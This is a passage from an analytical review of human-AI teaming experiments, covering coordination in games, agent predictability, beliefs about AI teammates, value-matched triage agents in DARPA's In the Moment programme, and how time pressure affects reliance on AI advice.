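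They also compared each team with two players who do not affect each other. If each player misses 40% of balls alone, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same ball 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. The *capacity coefficient* is this figure minus the team's actual miss rate:

C = p(A) × p(B) − p(AB).

A team that misses 30% of balls would score 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14. Human pairs and human-machine teams both scored below zero on average, whether they collaborated or competed, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that teamwork impairs performance. But the benchmark assumes that both players try for every ball. If two players split the screen perfectly and each covered their half as well as they played alone, they would still miss 40% of balls and score −0.24, so a negative score can result from a sensible division of labour.

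The coefficient is more useful for comparing teams because it accounts for how well each player did alone. The people who played with machines were on average seven years older than those in human pairs, so they may have been slower. Human pairs still scored 0.055 higher on the coefficient. Shared goals probably also gave human-machine teams a small benefit on this measure (p = 0.023). The shortfall from the benchmark was largest with three balls per player and smallest with one and nine, so it did not rise steadily with workload.

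Participants received £5 regardless of how well they played. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that instructions without a financial incentive may have created only weak feelings of cooperation or rivalry.

### A partner that takes the best targets

A machine can have the same goal as a person and still get in the way. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played a game in which they and an AI agent caught moving targets in a circular arena. Each target was worth up to 15 points and disappeared when it was caught or reached the edge. When a player clicked on a target, the game steered the player's avatar towards it. All points counted towards a team score, and participants knew they were supposed to maximise it.

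Each person played three-minute rounds with two of five agents. Some played first with at most five targets on the screen at once and then with at most fifteen, and others did the reverse. After each pair of rounds, each person chose the agent they preferred.

| Agent | How it chose targets | Chosen over other agents, 5 targets | Chosen over other agents, 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ignorant* | Planned the best sequence of up to three catches and ignored the person's choices | 20% | 23% |
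| *Omit* | Did the same, but left out targets the person was about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| *Divide* | Like Omit, but stayed in the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| *Delay* | Like Omit, but waited about as long as the person did before each new choice | 50% | 54% |
| *Bottom-Feeder* | Like Omit, but went for the targets worth least | 67% | 44% |

With five targets, teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent, closely followed by Omit. With fifteen, teams scored slightly higher with Omit, but the data did not support a real difference between the two agents. People rejected the Ignorant agent in about four out of five comparisons, even though their teams scored as well with it as with the more considerate Omit, or slightly better.

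Ignoring the person can have little effect on the team's total, because leaving her target to her gains points when she can catch it and loses them when she cannot. Suppose she is heading for a target worth 12 points and another worth 4 is about to leave the arena. If the Ignorant agent takes the 12 first, her trip is wasted and the 4 escapes, so the team gets 12 points. With Omit, the agent catches the 4 and leaves the 12 to her, so the team gets 16 points if she catches it but only 4 if she is too slow.

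The Ignorant agent scored more than any other agent, but at the person's expense, since people scored less with it than with any other. Mayer and colleagues found that people preferred agents whose scores were close to their own. With five targets, people also avoided agents that often took a target the person had already chosen. How high either score was had no clear effect on their preference. The scores and other game measures together predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing, while people's ratings of the agents predicted more than 80%. This fits the earlier result from the card game Hanabi, where the final score poorly predicted which AI players people liked.

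The Ignorant agent was fully aligned in its goal weights, because it valued every target exactly as the instructions told the person to. Its weakness was ignoring what she was already doing. Identical values can make this problem worse, since two players who agree on the best target will both go after it.

The Bottom-Feeder had the opposite values, yet with five targets it was the most popular agent. It left the valuable targets to the person and collected those the person would probably have ignored. With fifteen targets, there were enough valuable ones for both players, so the agent wasted time on low-value ones, and people rated it less competent than the other agents. It seems people can welcome a partner with different priorities when the difference divides the work usefully.

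The result shows that a test measuring only the score can mislead designers. The Ignorant agent would do well in such a test, but people would seldom choose it as a partner. Mayer and colleagues made participants finish every round, so the team score does not include what a team would lose if the person switched the agent off. They also varied the number of available targets but not the pace of the game, so comparing five targets with fifteen does not show the effect of having less time.

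### Whether people need a similar partner or a predictable one

A person can easily predict a machine that gives each goal the same weight she does. Any benefit from alignment might therefore come from predictability, and a machine with different weights might do just as well if people could tell what it was about to do.

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) varied how predictable the agents were but kept the goal the same. Thirty people defended cities from falling missiles with the help of agents that aimed a crosshair. The person could take over the aiming at any moment, and only the person could fire. Each round lasted 90 seconds. Missiles appeared every four seconds in the first round, every two seconds in the second and once per second in the third.

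All five agents aimed at missiles, but only one made no errors. The two unpredictable agents scattered their aim at random around the target. The two predictable agents also had some random scatter, but their aim was consistently off in one direction, such as above and to the right. In simulations without a person, the more reliable agent of each type hit about 70% of missiles and the other hit about 30%.

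| Partner | Missiles destroyed | Seconds per round the person aimed | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Trust (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 | Not reported | Not applicable |
| Reliable, predictable | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Reliable, unpredictable | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Unreliable, predictable | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Unreliable, unpredictable | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
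| No errors | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

Between the two reliable agents, predictability alone raised the share of missiles destroyed by 10 percentage points (p < 0.0001). It also raised trust and reduced workload and the time people spent correcting the aim. This is probably because a person who knows the crosshair will land too high and to the right can prepare the correction. If the error could go in any direction, she has to see it first, and by then the missile has moved.

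The comparison depends on the two agents performing equally well without a person. Daronnat and colleagues found no significant difference between the agents' simulated hit rates, but this does not prove that the rates were equal. If they were, people added about 12 points to the predictable agent's performance and only about 2 to the unpredictable agent's.

Predictability had much less effect when the agents were unreliable. It slightly reduced workload, but people trusted the predictable and unpredictable agents equally little, and neither agent helped them destroy more missiles than they did alone. Daronnat and colleagues think they made these agents so inaccurate that people could hardly see a pattern in the errors. They also averaged the scores over the three speeds, so the published results do not show whether predictability helps more when missiles come faster.

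This makes predictability a serious rival explanation for any benefit of alignment in a fast task. Bhat and Shi suggested that people were less willing to rely on the adapting robot in their first search-mission experiment because it was less predictable. Predictability explains the second experiment less well. The non-learning robot there may have advised people to go in without the vehicle at every site, which would have made it perfectly predictable, but people still did not want to follow its advice and trusted it much less than the robot that adopted their weights.

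An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying both whether a machine shares the person's goal weights and whether it acts consistently. At the door of the building, with a threat level of 0.7, a machine with a safety weight of 0.5 always goes straight in. This machine is consistent but misaligned with a person whose safety weight is 0.7. A second machine could share her weight but make the wrong choice at random one time in five. If both acted without correction, the first would lose her 1.9 points on every entry and the second 0.38 on average, so alignment would matter more. If she could correct a machine only when she knew in advance what it would do, she could overrule the first every time and might do better with it, depending on how much she lost by making the corrections.

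### An expert whom people took for an AI

People's beliefs about a partner may also affect performance, whatever the partner does. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) studied teams of three that steered a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. Each had a different view, and random turbulence pushed the craft off course. The rings shrank during each run, from 2.5 times the craft's radius to 1.5 times.

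Ten teams had three participants each. In another twelve, two participants flew with "Alice", whom an introductory video described as a state-of-the-art AI. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer. An experiment in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine is called a Wizard of Oz experiment.

Teams that believed they had an AI member passed through significantly fewer rings (p = 0.0001). The difference was significant in the second and third of the three sessions, but not in the first (p = 0.11). Participants' trust in Alice rose over the sessions, and by the third they rated her help and leadership about as highly as those of a human in the same role. Trust was therefore not a reliable measure of performance.

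The two participants who flew with Alice also pressed their controls more often than their counterparts in all-human teams, although Alice made inputs about as often as a human speed pilot did. These participants talked less, and their larger pupils and more frequent blinking suggested greater arousal or mental effort. Qin and colleagues think the participants were trying to make up for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings, and that this disrupted the team's coordination.

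In a follow-up paper, *Teaming with AI*, Qin and Sajda trained a model to predict one team member's next control action from the other members' earlier behaviour and physiological signals. All-human teams whose actions the model predicted more accurately also performed better. This is consistent with the missile experiment, but it is only a correlation, and an action that a model can predict from brain and eye recordings may still surprise a teammate.

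The two kinds of team differed in more than belief. Qin and colleagues ran the all-human teams in one phase and the teams with Alice in another, with new participants, and do not describe randomly assigning people to the phases. The experimenter sat at a monitor while human speed pilots wore a headset, and her altered voice may have been harder to understand. She was also an expert at controlling speed. Her skill should have helped, which makes the lower score more striking, but she might have flown differently from a beginner and given the other two more steering to do.

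The analysis also excluded teams unevenly, dropping 13 of the 23 all-human teams (eight because of technical faults and five because someone missed a session) but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. If the all-human teams that completed all three sessions were unusually committed, they would have done better for that reason.

Qin and colleagues also conclude that an AI's presence did more harm as the task became harder. The gap was not significant for the easiest rings (p = 0.44) and was just significant for the medium (p = 0.027) and smallest ones (p = 0.049). But they report no test of whether the gap changed with difficulty, and the evidence for a gap was no stronger at the hardest level than at the medium one.

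Another experiment on belief found the opposite relationship with task difficulty. In *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, people who thought their third teammate was artificial did worse overall than those who thought it was human, but significantly better on the hardest task. The belief affected how well people felt the team understood each other, but had no significant effect on how similar their mental models were. These results, together with the lack of any effect in the Newcastle game, suggest that believing a partner is an AI can help or hurt performance, depending on the task.

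### Comparing human and machine partners

Any comparison between a human partner and a machine partner can mix at least two effects. The machine plays differently, and people treat it differently because they know it is a machine. In *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021), mixed teams of people and AI outscored all-human teams, and all-AI teams scored highest. Yet people in the mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams did. The AI players' skill could have raised the score while people's beliefs about them lowered the ratings, and comparing whole teams cannot separate these effects.

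An experimenter can separate the effect of the partner from the effect of its description by varying the two independently, so that some people play with a human they take for a machine and others with a machine they take for a human. Lee's clinic experiment varied only the description, since the aligned human and the aligned automation offered the same list of patients. In the Newcastle game, the description made no detectable difference, so the lower scores of human-machine teams probably came from how the machines played.

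Experiments on goal weights can avoid most of this problem by comparing two machines and describing both the same way, as the search mission did. People's beliefs could still hide part of the effect. If people who think they are working with an AI correct it more than they need to, as Qin and colleagues suspect, they will also override some good choices by a machine that shares their priorities. The aligned machine would then improve the team's score less than it would if people left it alone.

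## Triage under time pressure: machines set to a clinician's values

Triage means deciding which patients get care first and how much each one gets. Lee's participants chose patients without a deadline, but in an emergency, a clinician who stops to check one case keeps the next patient waiting. If a machine decided some cases as she would, she could leave them alone and more patients would get care in time. Alignment should help more here than in the search mission or the clinic, because the machine acts on its own weights and the clinician has little time to correct it.

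### Three ways to share the patients

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, simulated an emergency unit during a pandemic. A clinician and a software agent send each patient home, to a general ward or to intensive care. The clinician can see a patient's age, profession, marital status, symptoms and general fitness. There are too few beds, so she sometimes has to choose who gets the last one. Patients also get worse while they wait for a decision, so time spent on one patient can harm another.

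Seven healthcare professionals took part in the Netherlands in November 2020. Four had volunteered in triage, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. Each first sorted 16 patients alone, then worked with an agent under three designs, always in the same order.

| Design | Who decided | Basis of the agent's choices | What the expert could change during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
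| Advice | The expert | Choices made by ten people without medical expertise | Every decision |
| Division | The agent for some patients, the expert for the others | The expert's answers to a questionnaire | Which patients the agent decided |
| Autonomy | The agent | The same answers | Nothing |

In the autonomy design, the expert watched the agent and could use what she saw to correct its values before the next session. In all three designs she could read explanations of the agent's choices.

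### Four questions before the patients arrive

The questionnaire covered age, profession, gender and family situation. For each, the expert could favour one group, such as patients under 60 or patients with children, or favour none. The agent gave a patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. Each preference added 0.25 points for patients in the favoured group and subtracted 0.25 for everyone else. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 went to the ward, and the rest went home.

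The expert chose the direction of each preference, but the researchers fixed its size. Suppose she favors patients under 60 and patients with children. A 45-year-old parent with average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. A childless 70-year-old with severe symptoms scores 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.5. If one intensive-care bed is left, the agent in the division design passes this tie to the expert, while the autonomous agent gives the bed to whichever patient comes first. An expert who wanted her preferences to matter only between equally sick patients would not expect these two to tie.

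The score also leaves out general fitness, although fitness affected how patients' health changed in the simulation. An expert who cared about fitness could not express this in the questionnaire. Milli and colleagues' simulated robot similarly overruled people too often when its model lacked something they cared about.

The experts' answers could also conflict with outside rules. For example, the questionnaire let them put men before women or women before men, which a hospital might forbid. The experts had medical and ethical guidelines based on real Dutch ones, and the researchers told them to follow their own values where the guidelines gave no clear answer or were inappropriate.

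### What the experts said

In the division design, experts found the work faster than when the agent only gave advice. They all said they trusted the agent with its own patients. Two said reading explanations took too long, and they left patients with the agent without reviewing its reasons. One deliberately left patients with the agent so that those patients would get care sooner. Two felt little time pressure because they had noticed that the agent followed their stated values, so they could concentrate on their own patients. A technical fault kept one of the seven experts from trying this design, but some of the published counts for it still add up to seven, so the numbers are approximate.

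Other experts found the division design hard work. Five had trouble keeping an overview and felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. The agent could fill the last intensive-care bed while an expert was still considering who should have it. Matching the agent's values to the expert's does not prevent this, just as the Ignorant agent in the arena game got in people's way even though it valued the same targets.

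All the experts were uncomfortable with the autonomous agent, mainly because they couldn't overrule it. One said they seldom read its explanations: "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Two agreed that the agent had followed their stated values, but none felt that answering the questionnaire had given them control. Five ranked the advice design first because it left every decision to them.

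The experts' trust is weak evidence that the agent's values were right. In the advice design, the recommendations came from ten non-experts who had not had to consider a shortage of beds. The experts thought the recommendations came from other doctors, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". Many took the agent's disagreement as a sign to change their own decision. They were therefore ready to defer to an agent that had no information about their values.

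Interviews with seven people can show how a clinician might come to leave patients unreviewed and what reasons she would give, but not how common this is. The experts also used the designs in a fixed order, so they had practised more by the time they reached the division design, which may be partly why it felt faster. No expert worked with an agent set to someone else's answers, so the study cannot separate trust in a matching agent from trust in any agent. The simulation's screen displayed deaths and recoveries, but van der Waa and colleagues do not compare them between designs. They describe the study as exploratory and recommend that later studies add objective measurements.

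### When preparation replaces checking

The experts who stopped reviewing the agent's patients were relying on their earlier answers to four questions on a questionnaire. If those answers were right, the experts saved the time they would have spent checking each patient. But the agent would apply any mistake in the answers to every patient it affected, when the expert was least likely to check.

Suppose the expert in the example misread the question and, as a result, also gave priority to patients with a medical profession. If the 45-year-old parent is a nurse and the 70-year-old is not, their scores become 2.75 and 2.25. The nurse now gets the intensive-care bed and the sicker patient goes to the ward. Because the expert's mistake broke the tie, the agent no longer passes the case to her for review.

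Such a mistake could affect many patients. Suppose there are twelve patients, none of them medical professionals, one for each combination of three symptom levels, two age groups, and having children or not. If there are enough beds, the wrong answer sends four of them to a lower level of care than the expert's real preferences would. If she reviews two of the twelve at random, she has a 42% chance of missing all four errors.

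The experts' habits would make the error harder to find. They asked for explanations most often when the agent's decision differed from their own, but a clinician notices a difference only if she has already thought about the patient herself, and the division design saves time by not requiring her to do that.

She could do more of the checking in advance. The rule distinguishes only 48 kinds of patient (three symptom levels and four either-or questions), so she could read its decision for every kind before her shift. Real patients vary too much for that, but she could look at sample cases close to a threshold, where a small change in her answers would change the decision. Van der Waa and colleagues similarly suggest that agents could simulate how they would behave if their instructions changed. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, which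 draws on earlier research and expert workshops, recommends both prepared routines and continuous monitoring. The monitoring would still have to happen during the rush.

### In the Moment: algorithms matched to a medic

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wants to know whether people will delegate such decisions completely. Its In the Moment programme develops algorithms that could decide with no human in the loop, for example in combat triage. DARPA (2022) planned to begin with triage in small units and then move to mass-casualty events. The programme defines a difficult domain as one where no right answer exists and where trusted decision-makers disagree and face uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values (quoted in Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*).

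According to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the hypothesis is that people will be more willing to trust algorithms that can be aligned with them individually, with delegation as the sign of trust. DARPA chose Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms and CACI to evaluate them (DARPA, 2023).

The evaluation team describes the method in a set of slides, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The researchers give medical staff a series of triage decisions and use their choices to measure four attributes:

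- *Merit focus*: how far they favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, or otherwise take blame into account.
- *Affiliation focus*: how far they favour patients connected with their own military unit.
- *Personal safety*: how far they put their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- *Search or stay*: how far they favour looking for more patients over treating those they have found.

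These attributes resemble goal weights. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows one way to test whether a language model can match them. Its triage scenarios offer several choices, each labelled as high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion. The model must pick the choice that fits a target level, and there is often no medically correct answer.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how the company's system matches its choices to a person's values. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, after seeing a few examples from the same domain. A simple formula then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the person's scores. The model also writes an explanation of its ratings.

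Suppose a medic scores 0.8 on affiliation focus and 0.2 on merit focus. One option rates 0.9 and 0.6, and another rates 0.6 and 0.3. If the formula adds up the differences, the first option's distance from the medic is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 and the second's is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the algorithm picks the second. But if merit hardly matters in this case, the first option is the better match. Kitware has since added a step that predicts how relevant each attribute is to the decision.

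An algorithm that closely matches a clinician's values can also break an outside rule. If a medic favours her own unit, an algorithm matched to her would favour it too, even in an army that requires treatment by medical need alone.

### Whether people delegated more

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions made by algorithms set to the available targets closest to and most distant from those attributes, and by a baseline algorithm with no target. Participants then rated their trust in each.

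People trusted an algorithm more when its decisions were more like their own, but the correlation was weak. It was 0.22 when the researchers matched one attribute (p = 0.002) and 0.23 when they matched several (p < 0.001). Alignment therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust, even though the study deliberately included badly matched algorithms.

The results on delegation were much stronger. Participants who had to choose between the baseline and an algorithm matched on several attributes chose the matched one 85% of the time. Each one-point rise in the alignment score multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.75. A weak correlation with ratings is compatible with a strong preference, because people who use rating scales differently may still prefer the same algorithm. Kitware says the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber security,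 aims to raise this preference from 60% to 85%.

A forced choice shows which algorithm people prefer if they have to delegate, but not whether they would delegate at all. Park and colleagues' participants often turned down every adviser when they had that option. A medic who would rather treat all her patients herself still had to choose one of the two algorithms, and her choice counted towards the 85%.

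The journal article *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) reports the same kind of relation for decisions on which experts disagree. For an In the Moment pilot study, Smith and colleagues had 263 civilians without medical training judge AI triage decisions that either matched or differed from their own. A match raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87% (p = 0.02).

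One group in the pilot saw explanations automatically, another had to press a button to see them, and a third got none. Trust was lower without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Explanations had the most effect when the AI already agreed with the participant. If this holds for clinicians, explanations would do more to reassure those who already agree with a machine than to persuade those who disagree.

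These results concern trust and preference. McVay and colleagues report no deadline for the choices and no score for patient outcomes. Even without a right answer, the researchers could have counted each outcome separately. For instance, an algorithm that searches for more patients will find more people but leave others untreated for longer, and a simulation could record both.

### What a timer does to advice

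Time pressure can change how people use a machine's advice even when nobody's values are in question. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens by following a set of rules for each one. The best medicine earned 1 point, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have averaged 0.70 points on its own.

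One group of participants had no AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation and a brief explanation together with the puzzle. A third saw them only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A fourth got a random mixture of the three. In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, two with timers on the screen and two without. One timer set a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, with no penalty for taking longer.

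| Advice | Accuracy: no timer / timer | Seconds per puzzle: no timer / timer | Followed poor advice: no timer / timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 / 0.59 | 63 / 41 | Not applicable |
| With the puzzle | 0.74 / 0.72 | 48 / 39 | 51% / 56% |
| After a first answer | 0.75 / 0.75 | 65 / 56 | 37% / 42% |
| Random mixture | 0.70 / 0.65 | 61 / 44 | 59% / 65% |

Having to answer before seeing the advice made people less likely to follow poor advice, but it took 17 seconds longer per puzzle. For 16 patients, that would add about four and a half minutes, while those still waiting got worse. With the timer on, people who saw the advice at once earned roughly 1.1 points per minute, compared with 0.8 for those who had to answer first. "Poor advice" includes both wrong and merely acceptable recommendations, and people whose answers matched it may sometimes have reached them on their own.

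The timer did not significantly increase how often people who saw the advice immediately followed poor advice (p = 0.13). The design may have hidden an effect, because participants who had worked against the timer kept about the same pace after it disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without them.

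This time, the timers made people who saw the advice at once follow poor advice more often (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, this group was also faster than the other two groups with AI, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the three. Without timers, the three groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Accepting advice quickly was therefore a reasonable way to save time, but it meant accepting more of the AI's mistakes.

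People who often accepted poor advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis, the less accepting half of participants did better with the AI than either people or the AI did alone, while the more accepting half did not. A hospital could use such differences to decide which clinicians should answer before they see the machine's choice.

The alien puzzles had correct answers, and participants could check the advice against written rules. A clinician has no such rules for checking a machine's priorities. She can only compare its choice with the one she would have made, which takes about as long as deciding for herself. Clinicians under time pressure are therefore likely to accept more advice based on the wrong values, as participants accepted more wrong prescriptions, which would make alignment more valuable. This is an inference, and the effect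 may vary. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure increased or reduced reliance on an AI, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

None of these studies varied both alignment and time pressure while measuring team performance. The emergency-unit simulation would suit such an experiment, since it already elicits values and counts deaths and recoveries. Researchers could set some agents to a clinician's own answers and others to the opposite answers, and have patients arrive slowly in some sessions and quickly in others. Afterwards, each clinician could review the team's decisions without a time limit and mark those she would have made differently. If preparation replaces checking, agents set to the opposite answers should do little harm at the slow pace, when clinicians can take patients back, and much more at the fast pace.
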